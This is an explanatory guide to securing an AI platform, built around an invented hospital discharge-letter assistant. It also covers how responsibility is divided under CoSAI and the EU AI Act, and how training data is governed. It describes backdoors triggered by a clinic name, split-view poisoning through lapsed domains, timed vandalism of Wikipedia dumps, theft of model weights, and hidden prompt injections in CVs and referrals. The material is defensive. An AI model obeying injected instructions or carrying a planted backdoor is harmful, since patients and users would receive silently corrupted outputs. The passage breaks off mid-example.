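# Running an AI platform safely: model security, training data, drift monitoring and incident response

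## What an AI platform is and what can go wrong with it

An AI platform is the infrastructure and services used to train, adapt and host AI models and serve them to applications. An application, such as a chatbot that summarises reports or hospital software that drafts letters, usually contains no model. It sends text over the network to a platform, which runs a model on the text and returns the result. The party that runs the platform, called the platform operator, may be a cloud company, a model developer that sells access to its own models, or an organisation's own infrastructure team.

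The model provider trains and releases a model, and may also operate the platform. The customer builds or uses an application on the platform. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that in generative AI, more than with older predictive systems, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. So one company's mistake can show up in the product of another company with which it has never dealt directly.

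### From training data to an answer

An AI model learns its behaviour from data through a training procedure that developers write, whereas conventional software follows instructions that developers write directly. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. Training produces the final weights, which in practice are the model.

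In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. Nobody reads all of that text, and often nobody holds it in one place, because many datasets are lists of links to other people's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why most organisations adapt a model that someone else has trained.

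Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular use. To make InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the developers first trained the base model on examples of ideal answers. They then had people compare the model's answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its scores as the reward in a last round of training. A customer can fine-tune the resulting model again on its own documents.

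The operator stores the trained model as a file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file has the model without having paid to train it. At 32 bits per number, 520 billion parameters take up about 2.1 terabytes. Operators often shrink the file by quantization, which stores each number less precisely. At 4 bits per number, the same model takes up 260 gigabytes, less than many laptops can store.

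To serve the model, the operator loads the weights onto machines with specialised chips and opens an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. A typical request includes a system prompt, which contains the application developer's standing instructions ("draft a discharge letter in plain English"), and the user's text. The application may also look up documents and add them to the request, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Software joins these parts into a single text. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, the serving software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the response is complete. Filters may inspect both the input and the output. The response goes to a person or, increasingly, to another program that acts on it. An agent is a system that runs in a loop, in which the model's output selects a tool and the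 tool's result becomes part of the next input.

### Three layers and three ways to buy

Microsoft divides an AI-enabled application into three layers. The platform layer includes the infrastructure, the model with its weights and training data, the API, and a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer is the software people use, and the plugins and data connections that feed it. The top layer, usage, covers what people do with the application, including who has an account, what the organisation's policy allows, and whether staff know what the tool gets wrong. Microsoft asks for more attention to user behaviour than with other software, because a user's words strongly influence the output.

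This division is convenient, but it is only one company's. The *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has five layers and separates the platform from the supply chain that delivers the model. Who is responsible for a defect in a purchased model can depend on which division the parties had in mind.

How much of the stack a customer runs depends on what it buys. With software as a service (SaaS), such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the vendor runs the model and the application, and the customer decides who uses it and with what data. With platform as a service (PaaS), such as Azure AI Foundry, the customer writes its own application and calls a model that the operator hosts. Microsoft describes the model's design, tuning and integration as shared work here. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and brings its own model, as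 Microsoft puts it. Its engineers do most of what a platform operator does.

According to Microsoft's customer training page *Describe the shared responsibility model*, customers remain responsible for their data, user accounts, devices and configuration choices under all three arrangements. Microsoft also recommends that customers start with finished software and build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and AI security. That is reasonable advice for a small team, though Microsoft sells the finished software. Finished software is convenient, but a customer that runs neither the model nor the application has little say over when either changes.

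### An example: discharge letters

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters from the notes in patients' records. Each draft sets out the diagnosis, medicines and follow-up. A software firm built the assistant on a managed platform by fine-tuning another company's model on 60,000 letters. The assistant receives 40,000 requests a day, and clinicians check 200 of its outputs, or one in 200.

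Each draft involves four organisations: the hospital group, which is the only one that sees the patient; the software firm; the platform operator, which is the only one that sees the machines; and the model provider.

### What can go wrong

Vassilev and colleagues group attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it produce what the attacker wants, a privacy attack extracts restricted information, and a misuse attack gets round the owner's limits on outputs. They also group attacks by what the attacker controls: training data, the model itself, the queries it receives, or outside material it reads while working. The second grouping is more practical for an operator because each kind of control corresponds to a point between data and answer that someone can protect.

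Someone who controls training data can poison it by adding or altering data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If a dataset is a list of links, an attacker can buy a lapsed web domain that the list still includes and put new content there. A poisoner often wants to create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. At the hospital group, someone with access to the 60,000 letters could add some that name one clinic and omit a warning about blood thinners. The fine-tuned model might then draft good letters until that clinic's name came up. The software firm could also acquire a backdoor by using a ready-made model from outside. An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor already in it, which Vassilev and colleagues class as model poisoning, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both later fine-tuning and additional safety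 training.

The model's weights are themselves a target. An employee or intruder who copies the hospital's model gets the base model and whatever it has memorised from 60,000 letters about patients. The thief can also prepare attacks offline, or fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses anything. An intruder with permission to write to the storage can quietly replace the file with an altered one, and every draft will then come from the altered model. Model extraction is slower but needs no break-in. An attacker sends carefully chosen queries and uses the answers to work out the weights. Researchers have recovered one layer of the weights of commercial language models this way. That is far less than the whole model, so copying the file remains the greater danger.

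An attacker can send hostile requests without access to the training data or the weights. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and tries, for instance, to get the model to ignore its restrictions (a jailbreak). In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read on another person's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. At the hospital, a scanned referral could contain invisible instructions for the assistant to leave out an allergy, and the doctor who requested the draft would see nothing odd.

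Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, in the right answers to them, or in the model's behaviour. It can happen without an attacker. For example, if new guidance halves the recommended dose of a common drug, letters that repeat the old dose become wrong even though the model's weights have not changed.

The platform can also cause faults. An operator might update its output filter, and the new version might wrongly flag opioid doses as talk of drug abuse and delete them from the drafts. Or the operator might save memory by switching to a quantized copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the loss of precision makes a model easier to attack, and they cite work in which widely used quantization methods turned an apparently benign model into a harmful one. Tests on the original model therefore don't show that the quantized copy is safe.

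The NIST taxonomy covers only part of this list. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional cyberattacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, so the theft of a weights file in a break-in is outside their scope, as are design flaws and other faults that involve no attacker. An operator that followed only this document would be ready for poisoning, extraction and hostile requests, but not for drift or its own botched updates. All of these problems can look the same on a clinician's screen. A draft that omits a blood thinner may come from a poisoned letter, a swapped file, a hidden instruction, outdated training or an overly strict filter, and each needs a different repair.

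### Why ordinary software security is not enough

An AI platform is software on servers, and it needs patched systems, access controls and network defences like any other. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk, *AI RMF 1.0*, listed gaps in existing guidance. These included model extraction and other attacks specific to machine learning, as well as the risks of taking a model trained in one domain and fine-tuning it for another, as the software firm in the example has done.

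A model is harder to repair than a conventional program. If a conventional program drops allergies from letters, an engineer can find the faulty lines, correct them and test the correction. A model has no such lines because its behaviour arises from billions of weights acting together, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they audit open-source code. The developer can retrain the model without the offending data, which is thorough but expensive, or adjust the existing weights to remove the data's influence, which is cheaper but less certain to work. Either method can also change behaviour the developer did not intend to change. The operator can also leave the model as it is and put a filter around it.

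Hostile requests show the same difficulty. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the form as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to this attack, since a language model also receives data and instructions through one channel. David C accepts the comparison but thinks it is dangerous, because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. Developers can enforce the difference between commands and data in a database, but a language model only predicts the next token from a single run of text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should limit the damage a misled model can do. The two sources agree on the mechanism, and his doubt about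 a full fix is hard to refute, because training a model to favour some instructions over others changes the odds that an attack succeeds but does not create a boundary between instructions and data.

An operator also cannot rely on a proof that a model is secure. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Some results suggest instead that vulnerabilities will remain, including one that holds that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. They still recommend testing before release, because it prevents many attacks and makes the rest harder.

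Finally, the behaviour is probabilistic. The serving software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same request can produce a sound letter in the morning and a faulty one in the afternoon. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence, and reliability has to be judged by the rate of faults. Suppose one draft in 1,000 at the hospital group omits a medicine, which makes 40 faulty drafts a day. If the clinicians choose the 200 drafts they check each day at random and recognise every fault they see, their chance of finding at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. On average they would need five or six days to find the first, and by then the assistant would have produced about 220 faulty drafts.

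## Dividing responsibility between platform, model provider and customer

Suppose a doctor at the hospital group notices that a discharge letter has left out a blood thinner. The software firm says its tests passed, the platform operator says its servers ran normally, and the model provider says it never recommended the model for medicines. All three may be right, but nobody is responsible for finding the fault. The parties should assign that responsibility when they sign their contracts.

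CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition approved in May, is one of the more detailed attempts to standardize how responsibility is divided. In its announcement, CoSAI (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors, and warns that individual members may not share the views in it. Most of those companies sell products for which the framework assigns duties, so customers should read it as a proposal from suppliers.

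### Five layers, eight roles and one accountable party

CoSAI's top layer, business and usage, covers an organisation's decisions about how to use AI and the sector rules it must follow. The information layer covers data and who may see it, including what staff paste into outside AI tools. The application layer comes next, followed by the platform layer, which serves and fine-tunes models. The model provider layer is at the bottom and covers the provider's training and supply chain. Unlike Microsoft's three-layer model, CoSAI's has an information layer, a model provider layer and an explicit place for sector rules.

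CoSAI defines eight roles: model provider, data provider, platform provider, model-serving operator, agent platform provider, application developer, user, and the governance body that sets an organisation's rules. One company can have several roles. CoSAI separates the platform provider, which supplies machines and access controls, from the model-serving operator, which loads models, checks that the files are intact and monitors outputs. A cloud company that hosts models usually has both roles.

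The central rule is that each component has exactly one accountable party, because if two parties are accountable for the same thing, each can assume that the other has dealt with it. CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024) both use RACI, a project management convention in which the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result.

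CoSAI divides the platform layer like this:

| Component | Model provider | Platform operator | Agent platform provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Model accountability and auditability | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible | Support |
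| Compute infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |

The platform operator is accountable only for compute, even in its own layer. The model provider is accountable for everything else, although the application developer fine-tunes the model and keeps it auditable.

The fine-tuning row looks wrong for the hospital group. The software firm trained the model on 60,000 letters that the model provider has never seen, so the model provider can hardly be responsible for their contents. CoSAI's definition of a model provider could resolve this, because it includes anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution. On that reading, the software firm is the model provider for the fine-tuned version, and the original developer is the provider for the base model. This division is sensible, but the matrix has only one column for both companies, so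 the parties need to record it themselves.

### Where the framework is unclear

CoSAI assigns training data governance to the model provider, and presents this as something the older three-layer schemes lacked. Microsoft, however, lists training data among the things to safeguard at the platform layer. CoSAI's own tables also vary by type of service, giving the customer "training data management" on a managed platform and full accountability for training data governance on rented machines.

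The parties can resolve much of this disagreement by separating choosing the data from guarding it. Whoever chooses a dataset can check its source and contents, while whoever stores it can stop an intruder from altering it. At the hospital group, the software firm chose the letters and the platform operator stores them. The firm's checks failed if someone slipped doctored letters into the collection before the upload, and the operator's failed if someone altered the letters in storage. This fits Microsoft's general principle that whoever performs a task is usually responsible for its security.

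CoSAI's summary table of service types contradicts itself. For rented infrastructure, it marks the platform layer as "customer-owned" in the customer's row and "provider-managed" in the provider's row. The legend defines "customer-owned" as meaning that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed" as meaning that the provider owns and operates the layer. The provider's row is marked "provider-managed" in all 20 cells, including for the customer's own business decisions. A more detailed table later in the document is usable and is a better basis for drafting a contract. It makes the customer responsible for the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring, and the provider responsible for computing, storage and networking.

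CoSAI also departs from its rule of one accountable party in places where the rule would be most useful. It assigns an owner to each kind of text that reaches a model, but on a managed platform it marks retrieved documents as "shared". Those documents are a main route for indirect prompt injection, and they include the hospital's scanned referrals. CoSAI also makes the agent platform provider and the application developer share accountability for how highly autonomous agents behave.

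None of the 17 rows in CoSAI's component matrices assigns drift monitoring. The closest, "usage monitoring and enforcement", covers staff using outside AI tools. The model-serving role includes monitoring outputs, but only for disclosures and safety, and the matrices have no column for that role. A hospital group that copied the matrices into its contracts would therefore have nobody assigned to watch for letters that repeat an outdated dose. It would also have no explicit row for checking that the model file in use is the approved one, although the role descriptions give that task to the model-serving operator.

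### The argument that the deployer should come first

Some experts would instead give the main responsibility to the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recorded this view in a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their own answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

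One panellist, writing from experience on the deployer's side, argued that much of the responsibility for privacy falls on the deployer. The deployer decides why and how to use AI on people's data, and is the only party with a continuing relationship with those people. It designs the data's route from collection to deletion, chooses the suppliers and negotiates their terms, and sets how long to keep logs and which staff can see them. On this view, model and infrastructure companies must supply safe defaults, but they don't control what the deployer sends or what it has promised its users.

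Another panellist similarly argued that the security vulnerability lies in the whole system rather than in the model, and that nobody expects a system to secure itself. In this view, a model developer that also sells access to its model has duties as a deployer rather than as a developer.

The panel as a whole instead gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high on most of them. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts assigned infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility, but still gave them, deployers and users moderate to high ratings on many risks. The usual argument for the majority view was that the developer's design choices affect every later use, so prevention at that stage has the widest effect.

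These results are of limited help in writing a contract, because the panel rated broad risks, such as loss of privacy across society, whereas a contract assigns tasks. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in their category of infrastructure provider, which combines companies that supply data with companies that supply computing power. A platform operator that runs filters and fine-tuning has more influence than either. One panellist pointed out that many developers switch on the bias detection their cloud company offers and trust it to work, so the operator's defaults and prices affect everyone downstream.

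The case for holding the deployer responsible is convincing for anything the deployer configures, such as which records the assistant can read, but weak for a backdoor in the base model, which the hospital group has no practical way to find. Even someone who fully accepts the case would still have to choose between the software firm that sells the assistant and the hospital group that uses it, because the survey's definition of a deployer covers both. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, and more data would not settle it.

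### What the law fixes whatever the contract says

A contract sets out what the parties owe each other, but it does not bind a patient who never signed it, and it usually cannot remove a duty that a statute places on one of the parties. CoSAI gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable, for $812.02 according to the framework document. The passenger's claim did not depend on whether the airline could recover that sum from a supplier.

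The EU's AI Act goes further and assigns security duties by role. Its two main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are products, or safety components of products, covered by certain EU safety laws, and systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The EU has since delayed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

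Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the security measures must address data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The system's provider is responsible for meeting these requirements. In the hospital example, that would be the software firm, if its assistant counted as high-risk. A tool that drafts letters may well not count, but one that recommended treatment would be much more likely to, as a medical device.

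Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The Act lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract only in the case of rebranding. The article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components and services, setting out the information and technical access they will give. This agreement is likely to be the main way the high-risk rules affect a platform operator that only hosts.

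Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". These providers must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

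That last duty conflicts with CoSAI's matrix, where the platform operator is accountable for compute. A model provider that runs such a model in someone else's data centre is still answerable to the regulator for the security of that infrastructure. It can meet this duty only if the operator makes the necessary commitments and gives it the right to check them.

Fine-tuning can also turn a customer into a model provider. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much computing power the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ if it does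 not.

The software firm is far below this limit. At about 500 tokens each, 60,000 letters contain 30 million tokens, so training on them three times processes 90 million. A base model might have been trained on 11 trillion. Each token takes roughly the same computation in both cases, so fine-tuning used about 0.0008% of the original computing power, against a limit of 33%. By the Commission's test, the firm is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model, even though CoSAI's definition could make it the model provider for the tuned version. It may still be the provider of the *system* it sells. Contracts that use the word "provider" should specify which meaning applies.

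Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these roles will work for agents. The Act's division of responsibility depends on clear boundaries between companies and on providers disclosing what others need to know. The researchers argue that when many companies contribute to one agent, responsibility becomes fragmented, and disclosure alone does not fix this. The discharge assistant is a simpler case because it drafts text and takes no actions, but it would become a harder one if the firm let it book follow-up appointments.

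### Banks and medical devices

For fifteen years, US banks used SR 11-7, guidance on how to validate and monitor the models behind decisions such as lending. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. CoSAI's framework came out more than five weeks later but still cites SR 11-7 as a current requirement, so a bank that uses the framework needs to correct that part.

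The new guidance, SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), it covers products from vendors and other third parties, including how to validate them. The regulators describe generative and agentic AI as new and fast-changing, and American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes their conclusion that such models "are not within the scope of this guidance". A bank therefore still has guidance on checking a supplier's conventional credit-scoring model, but not a supplier's chatbot built on a language model. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described a request for information on generative and agentic models as still planned. Until the regulators issue guidance on them,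 a bank has to rely more on its contract with the supplier for generative AI than for older models.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals mainly with the manufacturer. Under its long-standing guidance on off-the-shelf software, a manufacturer that builds another company's software into a device gives up control over how that software develops but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. If the discharge assistant were a device, the software firm could not shift that responsibility to the model provider. CoSAI suggests that a hospital would have to show FDA auditors who validated a diagnostic tool and what happened when its model changed. The FDA is more likely to ask the manufacturer, though a hospital has good reasons to ask the same questions. Model changes have their own approval procedure.

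### The hospital's duties, one by one

The table below assigns each duty in the hospital example to one party and lists the evidence the other parties should ask for. A model card is the provider's summary of a model's origin, test results and intended uses. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

| Duty | Accountable party | Evidence to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and screen the base model's training data | Model provider | Documentation of sources and screening |
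| Test the base model and publish its known weaknesses | Model provider | Model card and red-team results for the version in use |
| Choose and screen the 60,000 letters | Software firm | Record of where each letter came from and who changed it; screening results |
| Guard the stored letters and weights | Platform operator | Security audit covering those stores; penetration-test summary; access logs |
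| Load only the approved model file | Platform operator | Log of the signature check at each load |
| Announce and test changes to filters and serving | Platform operator | Advance notices; test results before and after |
| Limit what hidden instructions in a referral can do | Software firm | Design documents; results of injection tests on scanned referrals |
| Watch the drafts for drift | Software firm | Monthly fault rates by clinic and model version; record of alerts |
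| Pass on changes in clinical guidance | Hospital group | Dated notices and the software firm's replies |
| Decide who uses the assistant and how clinicians check drafts | Hospital group | Usage policy; training records; results of the 200 daily checks |
| Lead the technical investigation of a faulty draft | Software firm | Response plan; report of a joint exercise |

Some of these choices are debatable. The platform operator cannot be expected to know that a filter update will delete opioid doses from discharge letters, but it can warn its customers and run general tests. The software firm can then try the new filter on its own letters. The software firm is responsible for drift because it can see all 40,000 drafts a day, but it depends on the hospital's clinicians to tell it which drafts were wrong. CoSAI makes the deploying organisation accountable for incident procedures, and the hospital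 group needs its own plan for protecting patients. But the software firm is better placed to lead the technical work because it deals with both the hospital and the platform.

How the hospital checks letters also affects how much evidence it needs. CoSAI grades autonomous systems from level 0 to level 5 and gives document drafting as an example of level 2, where a person approves each result before it takes effect. At that level, the developer must build the approval step, and CoSAI expects a test of the human override every quarter. If clinicians read every letter before signing it, the assistant fits level 2. If they read only the 200 in the daily sample, the other 39,800 go out without approval and the assistant is closer to level 4. At level 4, CoSAI expects full logs of the system's actions and a test of the shutdown mechanism every month or after each deployment.

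### What a certificate leaves unproved

CoSAI sets out the minimum evidence each kind of supplier should provide. A model provider should supply model cards, training data documentation, bias evaluations, red-team results and a list of the software components it uses. A platform operator should supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a penetration test summary and its incident response commitments. A company selling finished software should supply whatever evidence applies to the parts it runs.

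A platform operator could meet every item on the minimum list and still serve the wrong model file. CoSAI's longer list for the platform layer adds the guardrail configuration and the model registry, which records the approved versions, and customers should ask for both.

A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's opinion on a service company's controls, such as who can reach customer data. Security is always in scope, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A Type II report is good evidence that the platform operator removes the accounts of staff who leave, but it does not show that the 60,000 letters are free of poison or that the model's drafts are accurate. A report for January to June also does not cover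 a model that the operator installed in September.

Customers should read the operator's audit report rather than rely on a logo on its website, because the report describes which services the auditor examined and which controls failed. It may not cover subcontractors, such as the data centre that houses the machines. It also usually lists controls that the customer must operate for the others to work. For example, a clean report on the operator does not protect a customer that leaves an access key in a public file.

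ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and reviews. The auditor does not test each model, so a certified company can still release one that makes errors such as leaving out blood thinners. The certificate may also cover only one division, so the customer should check that the scope includes the service it is buying.

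Neither document replaces test results for the exact model version and configuration in use. The hospital group's only contract may also be with the software firm, while much of the evidence belongs to the platform operator, and normally only certain readers may see SOC 2 reports. The hospital's contract should therefore require the firm to obtain the evidence, share what it can, and get new evidence whenever the model or the platform changes. The contract should also set out penalties and remedies if the firm fails to do this, since CoSAI leaves them entirely to contracts and the law.

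## Governing the data a model is trained on

If the hospital group discovers that someone tampered with some of the 60,000 discharge letters used to train its assistant, the software firm needs to know who altered them and which of its models were trained on them. The firm can't determine either from the finished weights, so staff must have recorded both before training in a data register, a catalogue with one entry for each version of each dataset.

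*AI Data Security* (2025) describes most of what such a register needs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but does not oblige them to. Uptake is hard to judge because nobody has to report whether they follow it. The guidance is version 1.0, so anyone who writes it into a contract should check whether the agencies have since replaced it.

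### From a source to a fixed copy

The developer first decides whether to use a source. The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible and avoiding web-crawled data for now if the organisation lacks the resources to check it. The hospital's records system is about as authoritative as a source of letters can be, but someone still has to confirm who exported the letters and whether the export covers every clinic.

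The developer also records each source's origin and licence, including who collected the data, when and from which system, what the owner allows, and until when. If a hospital later withdraws permission, or a photographer wins a copyright claim, the developer can use this record to find the affected files without searching the whole dataset. CoSAI expects the model provider to verify sources and licences and to track data from its raw form to the final model.

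The developer then stores a fixed copy of the data and computes its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Years later, an investigator can hash a file and compare the two numbers to check whether it is the one the developer stored.

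### Web data that changes after listing

Many web datasets contain links to content instead of fixed copies. LAION-400M, a popular dataset for training image models, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Maintainers often publish only the list because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each developer then downloads the images from other people's servers, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list.

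A picture can change between the time a dataset's maintainer lists its web address and the time a developer downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this by buying lapsed domains and controlling what later developers download from them. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the datasets they priced, which for LAION-400M is about 41,000 pictures. Another list, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed.

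The researchers bought some of these domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. One domain looked suspicious, but it belonged to a speculator who was serving adverts.

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image next to its URL. The developer then hashes each downloaded image and discards any that does not match. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Hashes also help only if developers check them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but nearly all the download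 scripts other people had written for those datasets did not check them.

Strict checking also throws away a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files, downloaded in 2018, for a dataset of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who discarded the rest would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, probably in large part because of harmless changes such as resizing. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes. An operator does better to download the data once, check it, and use the stored copy for all later training.

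### Content that was hostile from the start

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the content was already malicious then, the hash will still match.

Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of its English encyclopedia twice a month, and many developers use it for training. Editors remove much of the vandalism quickly, but the copying software visits articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a particular page. An edit made just before then can enter the published copy and stay there, even if an editor soon reverses it on the website. Carlini and colleagues made no such edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles this way, and into up to 25% in one other language. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well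 below those figures. Everyone who downloaded a poisoned copy would get the same file with a correct hash, so checking the hash would not reveal the changes.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back while editors correct it. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors reverse in time from 50% to 90%. A general crawl of the web has no editors and no trusted original. The agencies suggest trusting a crawled item only if it appears on many different websites, which makes an attack more expensive but also excludes anything rare.

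The software firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. If someone doctored a letter before the export, its hash is still valid, so the firm can find the letter only by examining its contents. That check matters because a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### Labels, changes and lineage

Each entry also needs a sensitivity label, which determines how the firm encrypts the file and who may open it. The letters identify patients, so they belong in the strictest class. The agencies advise giving an AI system's outputs the same class as its inputs. The firm should also give the tuned model this label, since the model may reproduce parts of the letters.

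To control changes, the agencies recommend an append-only ledger, in which staff can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If an engineer corrects a letter, the corrected file becomes a new version with its own hash, and the engineer signs it digitally. Signing requires a secret key, but anyone can verify the signature. Without signatures, an insider could alter the letters and replace the hash. If version 2 contains 38 letters that were not in version 1, an investigator can use the signature to see whose key approved the additions, but not whether that person was honest or had lost the key. The agencies also want developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

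The next record is the lineage, which links each model version to the data, code and earlier models it came from. Training software should write it automatically, because people forget to. For every run, the software should record the hash of each input file, the starting model, the code version and the name of the resulting model.

When the firm retires a dataset, it blocks new training runs on the data and deletes the copies. It keeps the register entry because models trained on the dataset may stay in service for years.

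### An entry for the 60,000 letters

The software firm's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Discharge letters, version 2 |
| Contents | 60,000 letters, about 30 million tokens |
| Origin | Export from the hospital group's records system, February 9, 2026 |
| Changes | Removal of 412 duplicates from version 1, February 16, 2026; signed by the firm's data engineer |
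| Permission | Fine-tuning of the discharge assistant only; ends January 31, 2029 |
| SHA-256 hash | 7c1e…a94f (shortened) |
| Sensitivity | Identifiable patient data, strictest class |
| Who may change it | Two named engineers, with approval from the hospital's records manager |
| Training runs | Run 14, which produced Discharge 1.1 |
| Retirement | January 31, 2029, or when the hospital withdraws permission |

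The firm also keeps a lineage table for its models:

| Model | Made from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge 1.0 | Base model and letters version 1 | Retired |
| Discharge 1.1 | Base model and letters version 2 | On standby |
| Discharge 1.1, 4-bit | Quantized copy of Discharge 1.1 | Live |
| Discharge 1.2 | Discharge 1.1 and 5,000 newer letters | Live at one hospital |
| Referral sorter 1.0 | Base model and 20,000 referrals | Live |

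Now someone finds a doctored letter in a file and asks which live models were trained on that file. An engineer hashes the file and gets 7c1e…a94f, which identifies it as version 2. Only run 14 used version 2, and that run produced Discharge 1.1, which is not live. An engineer who stopped there would answer "none".

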